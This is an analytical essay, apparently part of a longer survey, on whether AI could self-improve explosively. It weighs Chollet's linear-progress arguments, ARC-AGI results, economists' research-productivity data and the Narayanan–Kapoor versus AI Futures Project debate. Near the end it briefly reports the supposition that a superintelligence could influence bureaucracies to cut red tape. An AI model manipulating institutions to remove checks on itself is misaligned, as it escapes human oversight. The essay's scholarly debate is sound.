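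AI research lies somewhere between Go and biology. Much of it happens on computers, where researchers can often measure whether a change made a program faster or more accurate. But large training runs are slow and expensive, so nobody can try millions of them. Success can also be hard to define, because a program that scores higher on a test may not be more capable in general. AlphaGo Zero's method should work best for the parts of AI research with a quick and reliable score, such as speeding up code, and worst for deciding which research direction is worth a year of effort.

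AlphaGo Zero also didn't improve itself in the sense that matters for an intelligence explosion. Mastering Go made it no better at designing learning programs, which was Walsh's complaint about Deep Speech 2. A team of people designed it, using methods that other researchers had developed over decades. Yudkowsky himself said that recent progress in Go involved nothing like a self-improving AI. He used the program against claims about the limits of a single mind, and it is a sound counterexample to those claims.

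### One mind or a civilisation

Chollet supported step 5 with what he called a purely empirical statement: of the billions of human brains that have existed, none has designed an intelligence greater than itself. He concluded that a single human can't do it in a lifetime. But very few of those people tried, and nobody had an electronic computer to try with before the 1940s, so there have been far fewer than billions of serious attempts.

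The statement is still probably true, because no one person could invent computers, manufacture chips and write the software for a superhuman AI. Chollet's argument is weaker when he extends it to machines. In his MIRI reply, Yudkowsky pointed out that human brains didn't evolve for programming, and that a machine might have a larger, faster brain better suited to the task. People also work together inefficiently, because speech carries so little information. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online with the help of four strong players. One chess game isn't much evidence about science, where people can divide a problem into parts, but it shows that adding brains can help very little.

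Yudkowsky also questioned why Chollet wrote about "individual" agents at all, which is the more damaging objection. For everyone else, it makes little difference whether one program or a hundred cooperating programs design the next AI. Even if Chollet is right that only a civilisation can design a greater intelligence, developers can run many copies of an AI system, give them different tasks and let them build on one another's results. The copies would also have the books, computers and scientific knowledge that Chollet counted as part of civilisation's intelligence.

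Chollet expected future AIs to contribute to civilisation, which would then use them to build better ones, a recursive loop that he said had been running for a long time. If so, he accepted the loop and disputed only its speed. Machines might one day do most of the thinking in that civilisation, and in the first half of his essay he gave no reason why progress couldn't then speed up. To rule that out, he needed the claims about bottlenecks and linear progress in the second half.

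### Intelligence as efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet turned the idea that intelligence is relative to a set of problems into a formal definition. Intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it already knew, how much experience it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

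Priors are the part of the solution that the designers built in. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives in training. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that the system can't get from its starting state and the training examples. The full formula weights each task by how much people value it and averages over the whole range of tasks.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. Both start with priors of 0.2, but the first needs experience of 0.3 and the second needs 0.8. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.5/0.5 = 1 for the first and 0.5/1.0 = 0.5 for the second, so the first is twice as intelligent at that task. A program with the whole answer built in scores zero, however well it performs, because it has nothing left to generalise.

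Chollet claimed only that this definition was useful for research, not that it was the one true definition. It supports step 1 of the essay much better than the no-free-lunch theorem did. But the 2019 paper weakens the case against superhuman machines. Chollet wrote that there is no reason in advance to treat human efficiency as an upper limit, and that a machine that generalised better, or over a wider range of tasks, would have intelligence beyond that of humans.

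On this definition, intelligence is roughly the rate at which a learner turns information into skill. That rate may have an upper limit, since no learner can extract more from its data than the data contains, but nobody knows how far below that limit people are.

Good's argument for an explosion, though, requires a machine that is very good at designing machines, however inefficiently it learned to do so. A company might use enormous amounts of data and computing power to train a system to do AI research. Chollet could fairly say that the system's skill came from those resources and that the system wasn't very intelligent. But if it then designed a better successor, the loop would still have begun.

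### The ARC-AGI tests

The 2019 paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has three attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A task might involve completing a symmetrical pattern or counting shapes. Chollet wanted the tasks to require only the knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that people are born with or acquire very early. He kept 200 of the 1,000 tasks private so that developers couldn't prepare answers in advance.

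People could solve most ARC tasks without practice, but no machine learning method of the time seemed able to handle them. Chollet suggested that a machine that matched people on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this "highly speculative" and compared it to the hope, decades earlier, that progress in chess would lead to progress in general intelligence.

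Chollet was more cautious by 2025. In a remark that Willison quotes, he called ARC-AGI-1 the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. He said that a system that failed it had almost no ability to adapt, and that passing showed only some fluid intelligence. In a talk at the start-up investor Y Combinator, summarised in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he said the era of getting intelligence just by making models larger was over. He expected progress to come from systems that adapt to new problems and work out their own solutions, as a programmer does.

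A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, remained difficult for a little longer. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of its private tasks. On 25 March 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, released a third version, which it described as hundreds of handmade turn-based games with no instructions, rules or stated goals (ARC Prize, 2026). Players must discover by experiment how each game works and what counts as winning.

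*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the new test, measures intelligence by the number of moves a player needs in a game it has never seen. A system beats the test if it is at least as efficient as people on average across all the private games. This measure comes closer to Chollet's definition than those of the first two versions, because it counts some of the experience a system uses. It doesn't count the training a system had before the test, which for a large model is far more than any person's.

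People could solve every game. The best AI system in the launch ranking, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent, R&D World reports. In April, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in the scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

The improvement took less than half a year. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, reports that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. The table gives the score and cost of each run.

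| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credited the harness with the higher result and reported that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch. The harness can't account for all the progress, since 62.7 per cent is already far above anything in March. But it made a large difference, which fits Chollet's view that ability belongs to a mind together with its tools. It fits his conclusion less well, because engineers supplied the missing memory with software.

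The result undermines the second step of the 2017 essay, at least as a description of current AI. Chollet wrote that AI systems were hyper-specialised in extremely narrow tasks. Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96 per cent of the levels, in games that nobody had explained to it. ARC Prize found that it did so by writing down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in its own compact shorthand. In 2019 Chollet had proposed a similar approach to ARC, using a system that searches for short programs in a language designed for the purpose. He had also said that the deep learning models of the time could generalise only locally, a limit that Astra seems to have passed.

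ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores above 97 per cent by November 2026 for systems from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, including 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. These systems may have used an adapter harness, so their scores aren't comparable with Astra's 62.7 per cent. Smaller models did much worse. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 but only 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that the third test measures something the first does not.

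How much this has to do with general intelligence is disputed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that a definition tied to one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that class. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize itself said that a perfect score is not proof of AGI, because the games are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but said that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was. He expected many failures on open-ended tasks.

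The scores are weak evidence for or against an intelligence explosion. Going from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent looks like a 125-fold gain, but a test that stops at 100 per cent can't show whether progress is speeding up, and the choice of scale matters here as much as it did for Felten's chess ratings. The scores also don't show how OpenAI achieved the gain. It might have come from human researchers, more computing power or AI systems that helped to build Astra, and only the last would be a step in Good's loop. But the scores do remove one reason for confidence that no explosion will happen, which is the belief that machines can't learn unfamiliar tasks efficiently.

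Chollet now works on general intelligence, which he said in 2017 did not exist. His website gives his main interest as algorithms capable of autonomous abstraction, which he equates with "general intelligence". The change is partly in wording, because ARC Prize, which he founded, defines AGI by the range of skills people can acquire, not by all possible problems. He also founded a company, Ndea, and still lists the 2017 essay with its original verdict on the explosion. He therefore appears to think that machines can learn as efficiently as people, or more so, without setting off a runaway process.

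## François Chollet's argument that self-improving systems progress linearly, 2012 and 2017

Five years before the 2017 essay, Chollet had given his main reason why progress wouldn't speed up even if civilisation as a whole builds better and better AI. In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) argued that science advances linearly although its resources grow exponentially, and that a self-improving AI would soon stagnate. He already thought an intelligence explosion made no sense given what intelligence is, but he set that objection aside because he believed the argument about growth was enough.

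Chollet argued that the resources put into science had grown much faster than its progress. The number of scientists doubled about every 50 years between 1500 and 1900, then grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. Computers in 2012 were perhaps a million times faster than in 1960, but by his estimate computer scientists' knowledge was only a few times broader. He thought physics had advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before that. He argued that the first people in a field make the easy, important discoveries, and that later researchers have to work harder for smaller results. In information theory, for example, he thought no later researcher would ever match the impact of the 1948 paper that founded the field.

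### The simulation

Chollet tested this explanation with a small simulation of a new field with 100 possible discoveries. Each discovery has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Chollet made every value in that range equally likely because he had no data. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 points of effort each, and each picks the set of remaining discoveries with the most total impact that they can complete with those points.

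On average over 100 runs, the first researcher contributed 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet called this an exponential decrease and concluded that science gets exponentially harder. But in an exponential decrease each contribution is the same fraction of the one before, and here the second researcher contributed 39 per cent as much as the first, while the third contributed 79 per cent as much as the second.

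A square root fits the numbers much better. If researchers choose the discoveries with the most impact for their effort, the field's total after k researchers is about 816√k. For the first three researchers, the formula gives 816, 1,154 and 1,413, compared with Chollet's running totals of 801, 1,111 and 1,357. The square root holds for about the first 17 researchers, after which the field starts to run out of discoveries. With a million possible discoveries, it would hold for about the first 167,000 researchers.

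When total impact grows with the square root of the number of researchers, four times as many researchers produce twice the impact. If the cumulative number of researchers grows tenfold every 50 years, their total impact grows about 3.2-fold in the same period, which is slower but still exponential. The simulation therefore doesn't produce the linear progress that Chollet wanted to explain.

Chollet also wrote that it makes no difference whether discoveries get exponentially more difficult or exponentially less important, because the two are "strictly equivalent". They lead to very different futures:

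- **Rising cost.** Every discovery has the same impact but takes twice as much effort as the one before. Ten discoveries take 1,023 units of effort and twenty take about a million, but there is always another one to make. A field whose effort doubles every year makes one discovery a year indefinitely, which is linear progress.
- **Shrinking impact.** Every discovery takes the same effort but has half the impact of the one before. The field's total impact can never reach twice that of its first discovery, however much anyone spends.

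### An AI that stagnates

For his self-improving AI, Chollet assumed that impact shrinks. In simplified form, his derivation runs as follows:

1. The AI's first discovery adds 1 unit of knowledge and takes a time T.
2. The impact of each discovery is smaller than that of the last by a fixed factor f, so the second adds 1/f, the third 1/f² and so on.
3. The AI builds every discovery into itself and works faster as a result. With total knowledge A, it makes its next discovery in a time T/A.

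Total knowledge is 1 + 1/f + 1/f² + ..., which approaches a limit of f/(f − 1). Near this limit A hardly changes, so each discovery takes about as long as the last but has only 1/f of its impact. The rate of progress therefore falls exponentially towards zero, which Chollet compared to the progress of "a frustrated grad student".

The algebra is right, but the ceiling comes from the second assumption, and the model doesn't determine how high it is. The table shows the ceiling for four values of f and how long the AI takes to get at least halfway there if its first discovery takes a year.

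| Factor f | Ceiling on total knowledge | Years to reach half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 3.8 |
| 1.01 | 101 | 6.2 |
| 1.001 | 1,001 | 8.5 |

The first row is Walsh's halving series, starting from zero with a first gain of 1. In the last row, the AI knows 500 times as much after eight and a half years as it did after one. If f is exactly 1, so that all discoveries are equally important, the ceiling disappears and knowledge grows exponentially.

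Chollet acknowledged part of this, writing that progress could be "locally exponential" at the start if there were enough big discoveries to make. His assumptions produce an S-shaped curve, because the rate of progress is proportional to A(1 − A/L), where L is the ceiling. Growth is almost exponential while A is small compared with L. As in Walsh's series, a ceiling doesn't rule out large gains. In his reply to the later essay, Yudkowsky called the inference from a limit to safety "bounded, therefore harmless" and noted that a supernova isn't infinitely hot either, but nobody could survive one in a fireproof suit.

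Chollet added that the AI could make linear progress if someone gave it exponentially growing resources. This contradicts his assumption that each improvement has less impact than the last, because extra resources would only bring the AI to its ceiling sooner. To get lasting linear progress, he needed to assume that each improvement takes more resources than the last.

Under the square-root relationship from Chollet's own simulation, the AI would instead improve linearly for as long as plenty of discoveries remained. As it learned more, it would work proportionally faster, but each unit of effort would add proportionally less, so the two effects would cancel out. This is the case in Bostrom's equation where recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, and it fits Chollet's 2017 position better than the stagnation he derived in 2012.

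He also considered new paradigms, such as quantum physics or the transistor, which open up discoveries that nobody could have made before. He treated these paradigms as another finite pool in which the best are found first, and concluded that they too arrive at a linear rate. He admitted that if the supply of discoveries were infinite, progress would be proportional to effort. He told readers that he had no time to collect the data needed to test the model, and that they should treat it as something from "a random blog".

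### Bottlenecks

In 2017 Chollet relied less on a finite supply of discoveries and more on bottlenecks. In passages quoted in MIRI's reply, he argued that self-improving systems are common, such as robots that make better robots, military empires and personal investing. None of them explodes, he wrote, because when one part of a system improves, other parts "inevitably start acting as bottlenecks". He concluded that such systems cannot achieve exponential progress in practice and tend to improve linearly or along an S-shaped curve.

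In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet explained the idea with the example of a device whose engine pushes harder the more it accelerates. It won't reach infinite speed, because air resistance will stop it at some top speed, and without air some other limit would take over. The limits he listed for science were the time it takes to learn a field, the difficulty of coordinating more researchers, and the cost of experiments once people have done the cheap ones. He presented this as an intuition and said he wasn't trying to prove anything.

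Yudkowsky answered the general claim by pointing to world GDP, which has grown exponentially for a long time. He argued that everything the economy depends on must therefore have kept up, or people must have found a way to do without it. He expected even Robin Hanson, who had argued against him about fast takeoffs, to reject the claim that all systems progress linearly. Chollet's investing example is also evidence against his claim, because savings that earn a fixed rate of interest grow exponentially if the saver reinvests the interest.

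So Chollet was wrong to say that bottlenecks always prevent exponential growth. But the world economy grows by only a few per cent a year, so its history gives little support to the claim that an AI could improve itself in months. A bottleneck can also greatly slow growth without making it linear.

Chollet and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about AI research. Chollet wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky guessed that AI would progress about 50 times faster if researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, with access to computers but without new experiments in physics or biology. If researchers instead kept their ordinary brains and got computers a thousand times faster, he guessed that progress would speed up by a factor of five at most.

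Researchers who thought a thousand times faster would be fifty times as productive only if they had previously spent less than 2 per cent of their time waiting for programs to run. If they had spent a tenth of their time waiting, they would be not quite ten times as productive. Yudkowsky expected them to adapt by choosing smaller experiments that need less computing. This would work if small experiments reliably predicted how large systems behave, but much less well if researchers had to train a large system to find out. Even a tenfold gain would still refute Chollet's statement about brains.

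Some of Chollet's bottlenecks also come from human biology. Yudkowsky replied that new scientists spend increasingly long in education because people can't copy knowledge from one brain to another. Copies of a trained AI system already have its knowledge, though they may still duplicate each other's work or wait for the same hardware.

### Is scientific progress linear?

Yudkowsky "broadly" agreed that recent science looks linear. He blamed human bureaucracies, which he didn't expect to hold back a single unified AI, and also thought physics might be running out of discoveries. He gave no evidence that bureaucracy is the main cause. If it is instead that discoveries get harder, an AI would face the same difficulty.

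Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, agreed with parts of Chollet's 2017 essay, including the point that influential people rarely owe their influence to intelligence alone. But he rejected its title and its claim that science progresses linearly. He argued that scientific progress has been accelerating because scientists use their results to make further progress. For instance, physicists use computer simulations, and engineers use quantum physics to build better computers. He added that a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one.

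Barak's examples show that the loop exists, which Chollet accepted. On the podcast, he named computers and the internet as products of science that make science faster. But he claimed that growing difficulty cancels out the benefit, and examples can't settle that claim without a measure of overall progress.

Chollet later added a note to his 2012 essay saying that an article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen "now provides data" for his hypothesis. Collison, a software entrepreneur, and Nielsen, a physicist and computer scientist, published it in *The Atlantic* in 2018. They showed scientists pairs of Nobel Prize-winning discoveries in their own field and asked which was more important. According to UnHerd, 93 physicists from leading departments took part in the physics survey. Collison and Nielsen then calculated how often a discovery from each decade would win these comparisons.

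Physics did worst. Scientific American's *Facing the End of Science* reports that the field's rankings peaked in the 1920s and 1930s, when physicists were developing quantum mechanics, and then declined except for a rise in the 1960s. Rankings for chemistry and medicine were roughly flat. Collison and Nielsen concluded that scientists make the most important breakthroughs "at a near-constant rate" despite vastly more money and time being spent on research.

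If each decade's discoveries are about equally important, their total importance grows linearly, as Chollet claimed. But the survey alone can't establish this. The Nobel committees award at most one prize a year in each field, so the survey would miss a rise in the number of great discoveries. It also recorded which discovery people preferred, but not by how much. And it leaves out computer science, which has no Nobel Prize.

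Matt Clancy partly answers the problem of fixed prize numbers in *Science is getting harder*, an overview of the research. Many more scientists were working in 1980 than in 1950, so the best discovery of the year had more competition and should have been more impressive. The survey found no such improvement. Clancy also describes a study by Staša Milojević that counts the different topics in samples of paper titles instead of relying on scientists' opinions. The variety of topics rose through most of the twentieth century, but the rise has gradually stopped since the 1970s.

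The survey ends with the 1980s. Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018) quotes Collison and Nielsen's explanation that only three discoveries made since 1990 had won prizes, too few to judge. They saw the small number as a bad sign. Clancy mentions that the committees might instead have a backlog and want to honour older scientists before they die, but he doubts this because some recent work still wins quickly.

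This is fair evidence that discoveries of a given importance now take more people, but it doesn't show that progress would stay linear if the number of researchers suddenly rose. Chollet suggested on the podcast that resources adjust to keep progress linear because the research community expects linear progress. If so, progress is linear partly because of how much people choose to invest, and a company could speed it up by investing more.

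### Harder research and exponential growth

Economists have measured the same effect in technology, where progress is easier to count. Bloom, Jones and colleagues did this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2017 working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in revised form in 2020. They defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated this number from research spending and the wages of skilled workers.

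Computer chips were their main example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, or 35 per cent growth a year. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. For the US economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s and research productivity fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

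These results support Chollet's claim that research gets harder, but they contradict his conclusion that progress is linear. Chip density grew exponentially throughout. At one doubling every two years, a chip had about three million times as many transistors in 2014 as in 1971. Research effort rose 18-fold, so each researcher was adding about 160,000 times as many transistors per chip as in 1971.

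Research productivity fell while this number rose because Bloom and colleagues count progress in percentages. They admit that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Michael Webb, one of the four economists, defended counting in percentages at a conference described in Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018). He argued that a new material that makes transistors 5 per cent smaller is as useful on a chip with a million of them as on a chip with a hundred, so it should count as the same amount of progress. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why that should be the benchmark. As with Felten's chess ratings, whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. Chip progress has been exponential when measured in transistors but linear when measured in doublings, with resources growing exponentially, as Chollet described.

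Chollet could reply that transistors aren't knowledge, since in 2012 he counted faster computers as a resource of science rather than a result. That is a reasonable way to judge science, but a machine could quickly get better at designing other machines even if historians of science found few great discoveries behind its improvement.

Bloom and colleagues also offer a more flexible model than Chollet's. If A is the level of a technology and S the research effort, then

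growth rate of A = αS / A^β,

where α is a constant and β measures how quickly research gets harder as the technology improves. They estimated β at 0.2 for chips, 3.4 for the US economy and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields. The table shows what the equation implies over a long time t, first with constant effort and then with effort that rises in proportion to A, as it might if the technology were an AI that did its own research.

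| β | Constant effort | Effort proportional to A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (chips) | A grows as t⁵ | A becomes infinite at a finite time |
| 1 | Linear | Exponential |
| 2 | A grows as √t | Linear |
| 3.4 (US economy) | A grows as t^0.29 | A grows as t^0.42 |

Research gets harder in every row, but the results range from slower than linear to an explosion. Chollet's prediction of linear progress is correct for a self-improving AI only if β is close to 2. The chip figure doesn't imply an explosion, because a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't do twice as much research. The outcome depends on β for AI research itself, which researchers have tried to measure more recently.

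The equation also implies that linear or steady progress can be fast. Steady growth equals the growth rate of research effort divided by β. US research effort has grown by 4.3 per cent a year since the 1930s, so a β of 3.4 gives steady growth of about 1.3 per cent a year. If AI systems did the research and their number doubled every year, the same β would give about 20 per cent a year.

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, thought steady progress normally requires exponentially growing effort. He calculated that economic growth would have reached about 50 per cent a year if it had kept up with the 25-fold rise in the number of researchers since 1930. Someone at the conference objected that the world would eventually run out of people to turn into scientists, and Alexander replied that AI might supply the missing researchers. Chollet's model leaves out this possibility, because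 in his account of science the growth in resources comes from outside the system, while his self-improving AI gets faster but never gains more hardware or makes copies of itself.

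## Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on intelligence, power and slow adoption, 2025

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists at Princeton University who study how people evaluate and use AI. While Chollet looked for bottlenecks within science, they looked mostly outside it, at the hospitals, companies and governments that have to put a new system to work. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they expect AI to bring great change, but over decades.

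Narayanan and Kapoor gave little space to an intelligence explosion because their main argument doesn't depend on ruling one out. They wrote that the argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", since the benefits and risks come mainly from using AI, not from developing it. A reader could accept this and still expect AI systems inside a laboratory to improve explosively.

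### Power and human tools

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the popular picture of a scale of intelligence that ranks species and places future AI far above people. They argue that intelligence has no clear definition across species, let alone a one-dimensional measure. Davis made the same complaint about Bostrom's equation. They prefer to look at power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor write that modern humans are, in a sense, already "superintelligent" compared with humans before technology.

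Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among the tools people use, so they compare an AI system with people who use AI. They see no useful sense in which the system would be more intelligent than those people. They concede that speed matters so much in chess that a person working with a machine can hardly do better than accept its moves, but they think few real tasks are like chess. In the exceptions, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the parts that need speed, and people keep control of the overall system.

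An AI system could hardly outperform a person who uses it, because the person can copy its answers and should do about as well as the system alone even if they add nothing. Comparing the two helps with the question of who is in control, but it matters less to Good's argument. That argument works just as well if a person using an AI system designs the next system, provided the gains are large enough.

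Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Chollet that a mind's abilities come from its surroundings, but they don't conclude that this limits machines. They accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, and argue that people can keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, replied later in 2025 in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. On intelligence, the group cited a half-joking 2017 paper that uses the same kind of reasoning to prove that no machine can be larger than a human. Whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person depends on the measure, but nobody doubts that a jumbo jet is. This is a good answer to the claim that "superintelligence" has no meaning, but it doesn't provide the scale needed to say how fast a machine is approaching superintelligence.

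Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think the best people are already close to the lowest possible error in such tasks. The AI Futures Project replied that the supposed human limit keeps moving. It said that professional pundits would have set the limit in 1980, individual "superforecasters" in 2010, and teams of superforecasters by 2020.

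In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that this was their own point, because people get better as their tools do. That makes the forecasting prediction hard to test, because an AI can't get far ahead of a human team that may use the latest AI. The persuasion prediction is also narrow. They had already dismissed an experiment in which an AI persuaded people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily.

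### How quickly people take up new technology

In arguing that change will be slow, Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and adoption by individuals and organisations. Narayanan gives an example in a set of slides that shares the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*. A large language model is a method, and a code editor built on it is a product. Early adoption begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps. Adaptation, the last stage, might bring software that fits each user's needs. A sudden advance in methods doesn't by itself speed up the later stages.

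Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical case was electrification, which they took from the work of the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Chollet's 2017 argument had no comparable evidence about adoption.

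They found similar delays with AI. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Organisations have good reason to be cautious. The health software company Epic sold a sepsis prediction tool that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

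Generative AI has spread faster, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that counting users exaggerates the effect. A survey in August 2024 found that 40 per cent of American adults used it, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. The survey's researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people were 25 per cent more productive while using AI. Similarly, the journalist Derek Thompson has since quoted Chollet as saying that AI still can't do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish, even a translator's.

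The AI Futures Project thinks the boldest users, not the most careful, set the pace of adoption. The group cited a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for hospital approval. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. Figures so far apart must come from different questions or different groups of doctors, so neither establishes how much AI has changed medicine.

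*AI 2027* doesn't depend on the answer, since most of its story takes place in AI companies, governments and the military. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, also accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

### What they say about recursive self-improvement

Narayanan and Kapoor allow that recursive self-improvement might be possible and might bring "unbounded speedups in methods". They think AI development, which already relies heavily on AI, is more likely to be automated gradually than in a single moment when a laboratory achieves self-improvement. The AI Futures Project agreed that there would be no sudden jump, but pointed out that the face of Mount Everest is continuous too, and nobody would want to ski down it. An exponential curve has no jumps either, so progress without a single decisive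 moment could still be fast or slow.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suggested a limit on research itself. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but they doubt that progress keeps up. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have a harder time gaining attention in fields that publish more. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, has dominated for most of a decade. Automated researchers might make this worse by producing many variations on accepted ideas. But if new ideas get lost because human readers can't keep up, machines that read everything might find them. The citation study can't show which would happen.

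In the September guide, Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that they should have been more explicit about recursive self-improvement. They don't think it will lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design can't overcome "the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI systems". They also think researchers are nowhere near achieving it. In a footnote they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if recursive self-improvement happened.

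Bottlenecks in deploying AI delay its effects on the economy, but only bottlenecks in developing AI would slow recursive self-improvement. Nearly all the essay's historical evidence is about deployment.

### Whether slow adoption would slow the loop

The AI Futures Project's best argument is that AI companies can adopt new AI faster than hospitals can. Little regulation restricts how they use their own models, their staff are very skilled with AI, and nothing stops them from using a new model immediately. If the feedback loop of AI improving AI runs inside a few such companies, a hospital that still uses a regression model from the 1990s won't slow it down.

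Events since then support the claim about adoption. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company's staff wrote their code themselves until 2023, copied short pieces from chatbots for the next two years, and in 2025 and 2026 used agents that could write and edit entire files. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on an account of OpenAI's research team, wrote that 2026 was the year when such agents "really took off" there. Both companies sell these tools and have an interest in showing that they are useful. Still, a few years is much shorter than the decades that factories took to reorganise around electricity. How much this sped up the research is a separate question.

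Narayanan and Kapoor's other argument could apply inside a laboratory too. They think AI systems will need experience of the outside world to become much more capable, and that this experience accumulates slowly. AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, as better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, but this took over two decades because companies couldn't safely let bad cars practise on public roads. Much of what organisations know is unwritten, and many won't share sensitive data with AI companies. New knowledge in medicine or economic policy may require experiments on people, which societies are right to restrict.

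The AI Futures Project replied that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. The group thinks self-driving cars took decades because their software learned inefficiently from its data, and that future systems may learn at least as efficiently as people. The example is a little unfair, because a teenager has already spent some 16 years learning how objects and people move. It also leaves out the time it takes to prove that a car is safe. If human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, a company would have to drive its cars about 300 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that they do better, however fast the cars learned.

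Much of AI research needs no such proof, because researchers can test their changes on their own computers. Slow adoption elsewhere shouldn't delay that work, though it could delay research that depends on how people use a system, such as finding out why an agent keeps failing at real office work.

How much AI could speed up progress depends on the size of those parts. Suppose a company takes 12 months to build each generation of its system, nine for research and three for learning from customers. If AI makes the research ten times faster, a generation takes 3.9 months. Even if the research took no time, a generation would take three months, so progress could speed up at most fourfold. If learning from customers took only one week of the 12 months, the limit would be about 52-fold. The limit would also rise if each generation needed less outside experience than the last, as the AI Futures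 Project expects. Neither side has measured these shares.

Slow adoption might also slow AI research by limiting its funding. If customers take decades to find profitable uses for AI, sales may not pay for the next round of chips. But investors can pay in advance, so a company might automate much of its research before money runs short.

The AI Futures Project adds that a superintelligence could remove the remaining obstacles itself, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. This assumes that a system can become superhuman at politics before it has much political experience, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. The blog essay *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* likewise separates faster progress in models from the wider effects on society, and argues that better capabilities may remove fewer barriers to those effects than people often assume.

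### The joint statement and later work

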